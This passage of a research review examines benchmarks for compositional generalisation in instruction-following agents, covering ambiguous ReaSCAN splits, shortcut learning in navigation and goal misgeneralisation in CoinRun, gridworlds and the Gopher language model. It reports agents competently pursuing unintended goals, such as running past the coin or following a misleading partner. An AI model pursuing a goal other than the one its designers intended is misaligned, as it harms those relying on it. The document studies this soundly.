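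Sikarwar and colleagues tested this by changing how often red squares appeared in training. A transformer trained on 200,000 examples with no red squares did better on A2 than one trained on the full set of about 540,000. This matches their result with green squares in the simpler RefEx task. The network's input lists colour and shape separately, which probably helped it process an object it had never seen.

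A designer could avoid the problem by having the generator use red squares as distractors no more often than other objects. They could also make two versions of the split, one with red squares in training and one without. Comparing the two would show how much of a low score comes from learned avoidance.

### Why some relation items were unsolvable

The low scores on B2 have a different cause, at least in part. When an object sits in the top-left corner of a box, ReaSCAN describes that cell by adding the object's list of properties to the box's list. A small red circle in a big blue box then gives the same numbers as a small blue circle in a big red box, so no network could use that cell to distinguish the two, even if it had learned what "inside of" means.

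Sikarwar and colleagues fixed this by giving the box's colour and size their own places in the list. With their other changes in place, the fix raised the B2 score from 72.7% to 86.0%. So some errors that looked like a failure to combine two relations came from missing information in the input. The original scores for the 2020 baseline and for Gao and colleagues' network include items with this missing information.

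Kamali and Kordjamshidi's experiments also suggest that A2 and B2 are hard for different reasons. Reusing weights across layers, without the grammatical analysis, raised A2 from 91.8% to 97.1% but left B2 at about 82%. The grammatical analysis alone raised B2 from 83.2% to 90.6% but didn't help on A2. This makes sense if B2 depends more on working out which words belong together. However, the A2 scores varied by 6 or 7 points between runs in two of the four conditions.

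A more strongly factored design builds in the sentence structure. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) uses a pretrained language model to turn an instruction into a small logical program, such as "x is blue and x is a square". A neural network scores how well each object fits each part of the program, and the program multiplies the scores, much as Spilsbury and Ilin's BabyAI target finder does. Kamali and colleagues report the best results so far on ReaSCAN. But the language model had already learned English grammar in pretraining, so these results aren't evidence that a network can learn the structure from ReaSCAN's examples alone.

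### Artefacts that remain

Wu and colleagues list several side effects of how they generate the data. The most important for B2 is that "same colour as", "same shape as" and "same size as" appear far less often than "same row as" or "inside of", because they removed commands with simpler equivalents. B2 tests "same size as" together with "inside of", so an agent may fail because it has had little practice with "same size as" rather than because it can't combine the two relations. Scores on familiar commands with "same size as" would help to separate these explanations.

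The word "box" appears only after "inside of". An agent that reads "box" can therefore ignore "inside of", so even ReaSCAN has a phrase that is always redundant. Small objects are also rarer than large ones, because boxes need space for something inside them.

The grammar is also simple. A verb always comes first and an adverb last, and it is always clear which object a clause describes. An object can't satisfy a relation to itself, so "the object that is in the same colour as the square" never refers to the square.

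As in gSCAN, the agent always starts facing east. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for new directions or new adverbs, because ReaSCAN changes little about how the agent moves. The high scores in the table are therefore evidence only of how well the agent finds the target.

### Spatial relations in a parallel benchmark

Qiu and colleagues fixed gSCAN in a similar way the same year. Their relational task, mentioned earlier for its red and yellow squares, describes a target by its position relative to a landmark, as in "a blue square north of a red circle". Each of its roughly 32,000 different instructions includes a relation, which can be "next to" or any of eight compass directions. Word order matters here too, because "a red circle north of a blue square" has the same words but a different target.

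Each distractor is a copy of the target and may have a companion object. Qiu and colleagues used two rules to keep the answer unique. If the instruction contains "next to", a copy can't be near the landmark, and its companion must be a different kind of object from the landmark. If the instruction contains a compass direction, a copy can be anywhere, and its companion can match the landmark as long as the companion isn't in the same direction from the copy as the landmark is from the target.

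The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Withheld from training | 2020 baseline | Transformer without cross-modal attention | 2021 transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular scenes only | 86.5 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as target or landmark | 40.1 | 46.7 | 64.4 | 98.6 |
| Green squares together with blue circles | 86.1 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 99.9 |
| Yellow squares named as the target | 5.5 | 10.8 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
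| Targets north of the landmark | 81.4 | 86.3 | 59.3 | 99.5 |
| Targets south-west of the landmark | 81.8 | 87.1 | 49.5 | 96.5 |

Pairing two familiar objects in a new way, as with green squares and blue circles, did not lower scores. Cross-modal attention greatly improved the transformer's scores on red and yellow squares, but it lowered them on targets in new positions, by 27 points to the north and 38 points to the south-west. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the positions in training, where it scored about 95%. So a design change that helps with one kind of new combination can hurt with another.

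GroCoT scores 96.5% on the last row, so it can use "south-west" in a description to pick out an object after learning about south and west separately. But the same design scores 0% on gSCAN when the target is south-west of the agent.

### Later criticism and similar faults elsewhere

A more recent criticism is that ReaSCAN repaired only the language side of the test. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that once an agent has found the target in gSCAN or ReaSCAN, it can usually get the route directly from the grid and rarely has to work out which actions would achieve a desired result. This criticism fits ReaSCAN well but is less fair to gSCAN, where most learned agents still fail to produce the simple route to the south-west.

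Their alternative, TranSGrid, uses no language. The network receives a 6-by-6 board of digits and a target board, and must output a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift or swap rows and columns, or rotate 2-by-2 blocks. Any series that produces the target counts as correct.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles but only 55.3% of puzzles built to include moves that partly cancel each other out. Its score rose to 78.4% when they changed the puzzles so that the moves hardly interacted, and to 65.3% when they instead supplied every move except the last. They describe both scores as a return to roughly the ordinary level, though 65.3% is well below 79.6%.

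The target board already describes the goal completely, so G has little to compute and TranSGrid mainly tests P̂ and Plan. But a low score isn't clear evidence of entanglement, because a factored agent with a weak planner would also fail on puzzles whose moves hide each other's effects.

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026), another recent benchmark, also holds out combinations of operations. It trains networks to apply sequences of named transformations, such as moving or rotating, to objects on a grid, then tests them on new sequences. The networks do well on the sequences they were trained on but consistently fail on new ones. The task has no agent to steer or target to find, so the result is more relevant to combining operations, as in gSCAN's adverb splits, than to ReaSCAN's long descriptions.

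The fault that Wu and colleagues found in gSCAN also appears in robotics, in a more extreme form. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robots that follow instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring over 90% on its standard test fell to 0% after changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models' actions stayed the same even when the instruction was meaningless text.

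*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested when a robot model needs its instruction. In one part of LIBERO, the model still completed 61 to 64% of tasks with unreadable instructions, apparently because the arrangement of objects revealed the task. This is effectively a blind baseline, so a score of 60% there needn't reflect any understanding of language. In another part, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction indicates which task is wanted. With unreadable instructions, the model carried out a single default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the right one.

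## When training data fit two goals equally well

An agent can fail a held-out test because its training examples fit two rules equally well and it learned the one the designer didn't intend. Yang and colleagues' robots may have failed for this reason, since they had only seen cubes go onto plates of the same colour. Something similar happened on one of ReaSCAN's splits, with an agent that searched houses for furniture, and in the video game CoinRun. In all three cases, the agent still moved competently during the test but often went to the wrong place.

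### A second "that is"

ReaSCAN's training commands attach at most two clauses to the target, and they always join the two with "and". In split C2, Wu and colleagues replaced that "and" with a second "that is". Compare these two commands:

- "walk to the yellow circle that is in the same row as a red cylinder **and** in the same column as a blue square"
- "walk to the yellow circle that is in the same row as a red cylinder **that is** in the same column as a blue square"

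In the first command, the circle has to be in the same column as the blue square, while in the second, the cylinder has to be in that column. A hypothetical room shows how the two commands can lead to different targets.

| Object | Row | Column | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow circle | 2 | 1 | Target of the "that is" command |
| Red cylinder | 2 | 5 | Shares a column with the blue square |
| Blue square | 5 | 5 | Landmark in both commands |
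| Yellow circle | 4 | 5 | Target of the "and" command |
| Red cylinder | 4 | 2 | Shares a row with the second circle |

An English speaker takes "that is" to describe the object just before it, and "and" to describe the target. But in training, "that is" occurs only once per command, right after the target, so the object just before it is always the target. A network could therefore learn that both expressions describe the target and fit every training example equally well.

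Sikarwar and colleagues make the point by replacing the two expressions with the invented words "tafyo" and "axyo". Someone who had only seen "tafyo" introduce the first clause and "axyo" the second could not know what a second "tafyo" meant.

Their transformer, GroCoT, scored 27.3% on C2. The 2020 baseline scored 25.7%, the network by Gao and colleagues 22.1%, and the 2021 transformer 25.5%. All four did about equally badly, though their scores on ReaSCAN's red squares ranged from 15% to 93%. One would expect this if they had all learned the same alternative reading.

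Sikarwar and colleagues checked this for GroCoT by changing the second "that is" to "and" in every C2 command and running the network again. Its answers were the same as before in 93% of cases, and 99% of its answers to the "and" versions were correct. So it was reading the second "that is" as "and". Because its answers differed between the two versions in only 7% of cases, at least 20 points of its 27.3% score on the original commands must come from scenes where one answer happens to suit both commands.

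They also made the opposite change, replacing "and" with "that is" in commands from the other held-out splits. On average, 93.5% of the network's answers stayed the same.

To correct the test, they trained GroCoT on 100,000 of the original examples plus 6,000 with a second "that is". It scored 85.6% on 4,500 new commands with one more level of nesting. The corrected split tests a somewhat different ability, because the network has now seen nested clauses and only has to extend them. But no network could have learned the correct answers to the original test from the data.

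C2 therefore can't distinguish a factored agent from an entangled one. The ambiguity affects only how the agent turns words into a target. A factored agent that had learned the "and" reading would pick the wrong circle and plan a perfect route to it. An entangled agent would also fail, so the two are about equally likely to score 27%. Passing wouldn't show which kind of agent it was either, since an agent might pass because it had learned English elsewhere.

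Researchers can evidently know about the problem and still fail to avoid it, since Christopher Potts co-wrote both ReaSCAN and the paper by Geiger and colleagues that defined fair splits.

### Red kitchens and green bedrooms

The ambiguity in C2 was accidental, but Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) created one on purpose in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*. Their agent receives the name of an object, such as "bed", and the view from a forward-facing camera in a simulated house. To succeed, it must get within about a metre of the object, have it in view and perform a "done" action, all within 500 steps.

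Every training house had a kitchen with red walls, a bedroom with green walls and a living room with blue walls. There were nine possible targets, three in each room:

- kitchen: fridge, kettle, apple
- living room: sofa, television, newspaper
- bedroom: bed, dresser, alarm clock

The agent could therefore find the bed by looking for a bedroom or for green walls. To make sure nothing else varied, Hoftijzer and colleagues gave each kind of object the same appearance in every house and removed windows and wall decorations. They trained the agent on 20 houses and tested it on five new layouts, with 1,080 episodes for each test.

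The agent found its target in 68% of episodes with the familiar wall colours, but in only 30% when the target's room had a different colour and the layouts stayed the same. On a scale that also accounts for route efficiency, where 1 means always succeeding by the shortest path, its score fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

A drop like this might only mean that unfamiliar rooms confuse the agent. Hoftijzer and colleagues provide better evidence with what they call deceptive changes, which move the target's usual colour to another room. These hurt performance more than repainting several rooms without moving that colour, and they made episodes shorter. In one example, the target's usual green was on the living room walls. The agent went there, saw the sofa and ended the episode without searching the bedroom. When no room was green, it explored much of the house before failing. Confusion alone would not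 explain why it stopped sooner when the living room was green.

Going to a red room to find a fridge isn't unreasonable after 20 houses with red kitchens. Good navigation depends on such associations, and the designer wants the agent to learn that fridges are in kitchens. Stopping at a sofa is harder to excuse, but the training may explain it. The agent had to distinguish a bed from a dresser because both were in the green room, but it could distinguish a bed from a sofa by wall colour alone. It may never have learned to recognise a bed independently of the walls.

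The agent had trained on all nine goals, so this isn't a held-out goal split. Only the pairing of goal and wall colour was new. But it does show that an agent can use its goal input and still pursue the wrong goal. The agent responded to the target's name, since different names sent it to different colours.

The remedy uses CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same space and through which the agent sees. Hoftijzer and colleagues encoded the phrases "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall" as vectors T₁, T₂ and T₃. At each training step they changed the image's vector I to

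I′ = I + α(Tᵢ − Tⱼ),

where i and j are a randomly chosen pair of different colours and α, set to 50, controls the size of the change. Adding "red wall" and subtracting "green wall" should make a green bedroom look to the agent like a red one. The wall colour then stops being a reliable guide, without any repainting in the simulator.

| Agent | Success with familiar colours (%) | Success with the target's room repainted (%) |
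|---|---|---|
| Original design | 68 | 30 |
| Variant that the remedy requires | 45 | 14 |
| The same variant with the remedy | 39 | 30 |

Hoftijzer and colleagues compare the last two rows, where the remedy cuts this variant's relative drop from 69% to 23%. But the remedy requires a design that performs worse to begin with, and after repainting, the agent with the remedy does no better than the original agent did without it.

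The designer also has to know what the shortcut is before describing it in words. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that for a shortcut as simple as wall colour, randomising the colours in the simulator may work just as well. They intend their method for simulators that are hard to modify, and hope to extend it to subtler associations, such as pillows always being on beds.

### CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

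*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles and monsters. The only reward is for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right. In every level, an agent therefore earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

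Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It collected some coins by running into them on the way.

Those accidental coins can make the agent look better than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moves right and sometimes jumps got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, did a similar check by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward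 as when it could see the coin.

Slightly varying the coin's position in training changed the result. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agents ran past it in the test, and even 2% cut these failures to roughly a third. Shah and colleagues tried a milder change, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level, including the first 80%, where they had never seen one in training. So the network could learn to go to the coin, but the original levels hadn't required it.

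It is less clear what the original agent had learned to pursue, because two parts of it had learned different things. When Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. The critic, the part that estimates how much reward to expect and guides learning, had learned to value the wall. It gave its highest values when the agent was just about to reach the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its values.

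"Move right" looks more like a habit than a goal by the standard of the rat experiments that Abel and Ho describe. Koch and colleagues use "goal" more loosely, counting something as an agent's goal if describing the agent as pursuing it helps predict its behaviour. That definition is sensible if the concern is what the agent will do, but meeting it doesn't imply that the agent has a planner that someone could redirect to the coin.

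Koch and colleagues first called such cases objective robustness failures, and later adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the test setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal. An agent counts as capable if a small amount of further training or prompting would be enough for it to do the task well. This excludes agents that break down. For example, when they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability. GroCoT seems to fit the definition well on C2, because it went competently to the wrong object.

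### What the missing goal input limits

The CoinRun agent sees only the screen. It isn't told to get the coin, so it can learn its goal only from the reward. This makes CoinRun a good test of which goal an agent learns from ambiguous rewards, but it reveals little about whether an agent can take on a new goal, because the agent has no input for specifying one. The agent's failure is therefore weak evidence about instruction-following agents, which also get information about the goal from the instruction.

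Adding the words "get the coin" to every level probably wouldn't change much. If the instruction never varies, the agent has no reason to connect it with anything on the screen. The words could help if the agent had already learned what "coin" refers to from other instructions in other levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) mention 2023 work by Starace that explores this idea, using natural-language task descriptions to steer agents towards the intended goal.

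A goal input doesn't remove the problem, however, since the house-searching agent and Yang and colleagues' robots all had one. Shah and colleagues found a further case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknown variables, in which it asked the user for their values and then evaluated an expression. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" The prompt had stated the intended rule, which was to give the answer once all the values were known, but the model followed a different rule that also fitted the examples, which was to ask at least one question before answering.

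Armstrong and colleagues instead supplied the missing information after training. Their method used images from levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the coin one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen reward function, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

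This supports the view that the original agent lacked one piece of information, namely which of two goals its designers meant. But the method is proprietary, and some of the improvement over 59.13% may come from the agent's practice in levels with moved coins before the test.

### Is the test unfair to the agent?

Both C2 and the original CoinRun test are unfair by the standard of Geiger and colleagues, because the training data don't determine which answer is intended. Sikarwar and colleagues call GroCoT's interpretation of the second "that is" reasonable because it is consistent with the whole training set, and they attribute the low score to a flaw in the benchmark.

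Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to identify the coin as the source of reward when nothing in training distinguished it from the end of the level. But they see that ambiguity as the reason to run the test, because they expect realistic environments to contain many features that go along with the reward in training and stop doing so later. Shah and colleagues add that designers can't vary everything in advance. Their example is an assistant that learns to arrange meetings in restaurants before a pandemic and has no experience of people preferring to meet online.

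Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the yellow star. This test had no correct answer, so the agent didn't fail it. But its choices show that it relied on colour more than shape, which would matter to anyone designing a robot to collect gems.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the test is clear. An ambiguous split is a poor test of whether an agent can pursue a goal it never practised, because a fully factored agent could fail it. But it can show how the agent will behave when the two goals require different actions, and for that purpose fairness to the agent hardly matters. If a delivery robot goes to the wrong house, the company using it has a problem even if the training data were ambiguous. The mistake is to report the result of such a test as showing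 whether the agent can pursue a goal it never practised.

Fairness is also partly a matter of judgement. Countless rules fit any finite training set, most of them absurd, so a designer has to decide which alternatives count. A model can still pass a split that is unfair in the strict sense, as the 2021 transformer did with gSCAN's red squares. C2 is more clearly unfair because the alternative reading is at least as simple as the English one.

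A fair test can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built datasets about whether one sentence follows from another and proved that they were fair. Standard networks still failed to generalise as required. Only networks designed for the task did well, and even they made mistakes. A low score on these datasets is much better evidence against a network than a low score on C2, because missing information can't explain it.

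Sometimes the agent gets the missing information during the test. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, it had a partner that always visited them in the right order, so "follow the partner" worked as well as "find the right order". In the test, they gave it a partner that went in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. An agent pursuing the intended goal could have started to explore after the first penalty, and by the second or third there was enough information to tell the two goals apart.

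### When the evidence is there but rare

In other cases the training data distinguish the two goals only weakly, so an agent loses little reward by pursuing the wrong one. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but the best strategy is to collect them while there are monsters and to collect apples once the monsters are gone.

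Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. In training it was rewarded for apples and never for shields, so it had the information to work out which mattered, but an agent that valued shields for their own sake did nearly as well in 25 steps. Training on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, fixed the problem.

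Koch and colleagues found something similar in a maze where keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Calling the test unfair is a weaker defence in these two cases than in C2. The agents had evidence for the intended goal, but training gave them little reason to use it.

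Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. They work out how rare such levels can be before training can produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal. In their example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

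Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible reward in the other levels and falls short by at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most α. Training only finds an agent whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, the corner-seeking agent is within that margin, and training may stop with that agent. After training, if a fraction β of levels are distinguishing and going to the corner lowers the total reward by more than C in each, the agent's average reward falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

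In CoinRun, an agent that only runs right still gets a moved coin in about 59% of levels, according to Armstrong and colleagues. If 2% of training levels have moved coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. Yet Koch and colleagues found that this small loss was enough to change the agent's behaviour in most cases. The theorem describes what training can produce, but in practice the result also depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

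Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to make the rare levels common by choosing training levels according to the agent's regret, which is

regret = (best possible reward in the level) − (the agent's reward in the level).

A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it isn't. If a second program searches for levels with high regret, it will keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score is provably within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same environment. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels has no such guarantee.

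Experiments in gridworlds partly support this. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the unintended goal. Existing regret-based methods produced fewer such agents, and the more advanced methods produced fewer still, but some of their agents misgeneralised too. These methods only approximate the ideal that the theorem assumes.

The theorem is also about agents with one fixed goal, like the CoinRun agent. For an agent that follows instructions, the second program would have to search over instructions as well as levels. In both cases, the program can choose only from what the generator can make. A generator that could move the coin would have fixed the problem in CoinRun. But if a generator's grammar never produces a second "that is", the program can't choose an instruction that contains two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that if no available level is distinguishing, another approach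 may be necessary, such as an agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

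## How training variety changes the result

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agents far less likely to run past it in the test. Similarly, the same network can fail on a held-out goal after practising a few other goals but pass after practising many.

### Learning "not" with 6, 40 or 100 objects

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room. The agent sees the room in first person, receives instructions such as "find a toothbrush", and has 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. Its network is conventional and has no special part for combining words.

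In one experiment, the agent practised finding every object in a set, but practised the word "not" with only some of them. Each room contained two objects. When told to find something that is not a box, the agent had to go to the other object. The test used eight objects from the set that the agent had never met in a "not" instruction.

| Objects practised with "not" | Accuracy on practised objects (%) | Accuracy on held-out objects (%) |
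|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 | 97 | 60 |
| 100 | 91 | 78 |

The agent that practised with six objects did worse on held-out objects than the 50% it would have scored by guessing. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a book" as a list of the other five objects, which doesn't help with a new word. When told "not a teddy", it more often went to the teddy, as it had when told "find a teddy". With 100 objects, the gap in accuracy between practised and held-out objects shrank from 60 percentage points to 13. Accuracy on practised objects also fell, so the agent hadn't become better at everything.

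Verbs for physical actions were easier. The agent practised finding 43 objects and lifting 31 of them. When told to lift the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it practised lifting about 30 objects and putting about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining ten in the right place more than 90% of the time, although the room always held three small objects to choose from.

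These are new combinations of a familiar verb and a familiar object, so the results suggest that the agent had at least partly separated the two. But Hill and colleagues point out that lifting works the same way for every object in their simulator, whatever its shape. Once the agent has reached the right object, it can lift it the same way it lifts any other.

### What the agent sees

Hill and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the putting task, in which the agent practised putting three objects on the bed and had to do the same with seven others that it had only lifted. They built it in the 3D room and in a 9-by-9 gridworld, where the agent saw either a fixed view from above or a view that scrolled to keep the agent in the centre. The figures are averages over five agents.

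| Environment | Practised objects (%) | Held-out objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, fixed view | 99 | 40 |
| Gridworld, centred view | 93 | 60 |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99 | 63 |

Most of the 3D room's advantage therefore seems to come from the centred view. The benefit didn't come from hiding part of the room, because a centred view wide enough to show everything scored 64%. The centred view probably helps because a bed two cells to the agent's left always looks the same. In a fixed view, that same arrangement looks different for each cell the agent is in, so the agent may learn separate responses for different places.

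A centred view doesn't fix every failure. Hein and Diepold gave their gSCAN agent the distance to its target in rows and columns, and it still couldn't reach targets to the south-west.

Even in the 3D room, the agent scored only 63%, compared with 90% after practising with about 20 objects. Hill and colleagues had also reduced the total number of objects from about 30 to ten, so the agent had less varied practice at lifting as well as putting.

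An agent that moves around also gets variety from seeing each object from many angles and distances. Hill and colleagues trained one network to identify whether the object in an instruction was on the left or the right in a still image of two objects. They trained another network, identical except for its output layer, to control an agent that walked to the object. Both networks trained on the same instructions. On held-out pairs of colour and shape, the still-image network scored 80% and the moving agent scored 100%.

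The colour-shape test was also mild. It used ten colours and ten shapes, and held out only four of the 100 pairs: red and green hats, and red and green ice lollies. The agent could practise "red" with eight other shapes. Spilsbury and Ilin, whose FiLM network scored almost zero on held-out pairs in BabyAI, trained on 12 of 18 pairs. The networks differ too, but holding out a third of the pairs requires much more generalisation than holding out 4%.

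### More examples or more kinds of example?

A larger training set usually has both more examples and more variety, so it can be hard to know which helped. Qiu and colleagues trained their 2021 transformer on random portions of gSCAN's roughly 360,000 training examples. On most splits, its scores started to drop significantly when it was trained on less than about 40% of the data, or 144,000 examples. Without cross-modal attention, they started to drop when it was trained on less than about 70%.

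A random 40% of gSCAN still contains nearly every training instruction, with over 300 scenes for each on average. So this experiment mainly reduced the number of examples, and it shows that quantity matters even when the variety of instructions stays about the same.

Qiu and colleagues then reduced the variety by removing cylinders, the colour blue and the adverb "while zigzagging". The new training set had about 110,000 examples, and the transformer needed more than 80% of them to do well. The researchers suggest it needed a larger share because it saw fewer combinations.

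The percentages exaggerate the effect, since 80% of 110,000 is 88,000 examples, fewer than the 144,000 needed for the larger language. But the smaller language also has fewer possible instructions, 288 instead of 675, so the number of examples needed per possible instruction rose from about 210 to about 310. Both thresholds are approximate, so this is only weak evidence that variety makes each example more useful.

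Without cylinders, "yellow circle" is the only phrase left that pairs "yellow" with a shape, so the network might be less likely to learn the colour and the shape separately.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the quantity and variety of training data separately. Their networks identify two properties of an object in a picture, such as its colour and shape. Each property has n possible values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other property. The sixteen-goal world described earlier has n = 4 and k = 3, so training covers k/n = 75% of the combinations. Yang and colleagues' robots, which were trained only on cubes going onto plates of the same colour, had n = 4 and k = 1, or 25%.

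Uselis and colleagues found that training on four times as many images of the same combinations made little difference to accuracy on unseen combinations, which was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. They conclude that generalising to unseen combinations depends on the variety of the training data, and that more data alone is not enough.

That experiment used k = 1, however, which makes the test unfair. If every red object in training is a square and every square is red, a network can identify the colour from the shape, and more pictures of red squares can't correct this. The failure is therefore poor evidence about the effect of more data when the training set separates colour from shape.

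Uselis and colleagues' other results are better evidence for variety. With n = 3 and k = 2, the data separate the two properties, but accuracy at recognising handwritten digits in unseen colours still fell by about 78%. When training covered 25 to 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was about 60 to 80%. Above 75% coverage, it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the unseen combinations to choose the best version of each network.

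*DIVE* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents trained to use tools such as web search. Increasing the training set from 12,000 to 48,000 tasks of the same kind didn't close the gap on unfamiliar tasks and tools, and the larger sets often widened it. More varied tasks did help, and the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation grew with the variety.

*Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (2026) reports that its model, which operates a computer's interface, could do more kinds of detailed task than its training set contained. The paper suggests that task variety may matter at least as much as the amount of data. But it uses a lenient standard, counting a kind of task as solved after one success.

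Variety may also explain why some kinds of novelty seem harder than others. Earlier studies found that transformers handle new words in familiar sentence structures better than new structures. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, propose that this is because the datasets contained many words but few structures. When they varied both, variety helped equally with new words and new structures.

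gSCAN has only four adverbs, and its adverb splits are among its hardest. The large gains that Ruis and Lake's modular agent made with invented adverbs fit this explanation.

### XLand's held-out games

In 2021, DeepMind made training much more varied with XLand, a 3D world with automatically generated landscapes and games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained an agent on about 700,000 games and tested it on games it had never played.

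XLand builds goals from 212 predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. Each one says that a player or object is holding, seeing, near or on something else, as in "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal has one or more options, and each option is a list of predicates or their negations. For example, a goal could be

(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent).

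The agent earns a point for each step when all the predicates in at least one of its goal's options are true. An episode lasts 900 steps, so the maximum score is 900. The agent receives its goal as an input but never sees its score or its opponent's goal. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three predicates each.

A game consists of one goal for each player. Stooke and colleagues generated 1,678 test pairs of a game and a world, and combined each with seven kinds of opponent to make 11,746 test tasks. They did not train agents on these tasks or on a separate validation set, which they used to guide training. They removed from the validation set any game or world within a certain distance of the test set. This is stricter than the practice on ReaSCAN, where researchers used examples from the held-out splits to choose networks.

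The distance between two goals is the share of possible situations in which exactly one of them earns a point. A situation is a list of which predicates are true. If the predicates can be true or false independently, the distances are as follows.

| Pair of goals | Distance |
|---|---|
| "See the purple sphere" and "see the yellow sphere" | 0.50 |
| Three predicates each, none in common | 0.22 |
| Three predicates each, two in common | 0.13 |

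By this measure, the two long goals with nothing in common are closer than the two short goals that differ in a single colour. Goals with three predicates are rarely satisfied, so in most situations neither long goal gives the agent any reward. The measure guarantees that two goals reward different situations, but it's a poor guide to how much new behaviour a goal requires.

### New games, new goals and new worlds

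Holding out a game is also different from holding out a goal. Stooke and colleagues held out hide and seek, where the seeker's goal is to see the opponent. The agent had already practised that goal in games where the opponent was trying to do something other than hide. Hide and seek was new because of the opponent's goal, which the agent can't see.

The hold-out procedure removed whole games, so the agent could still train on the individual predicates, and goals with a single predicate were almost certainly familiar. Ignoring negations, there are 22,366 possible pairs of predicates. As a rough estimate, if the agent had seen one randomly chosen pair in each of the 700,000 games, each pair would have come up about 31 times on average. There are about 1.6 million sets of three, so many of those would have been new.

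The worlds were new in a similarly limited sense. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles alone have more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, so the agent constantly practised in unfamiliar ones, but all were built from the same kinds of floor and ramp. A typical test task therefore combined a new layout with a new game made of familiar parts. The overall scores don't show how much each kind of novelty contributed, but separate scores for practised goals in new worlds and for new goals in practised worlds would.

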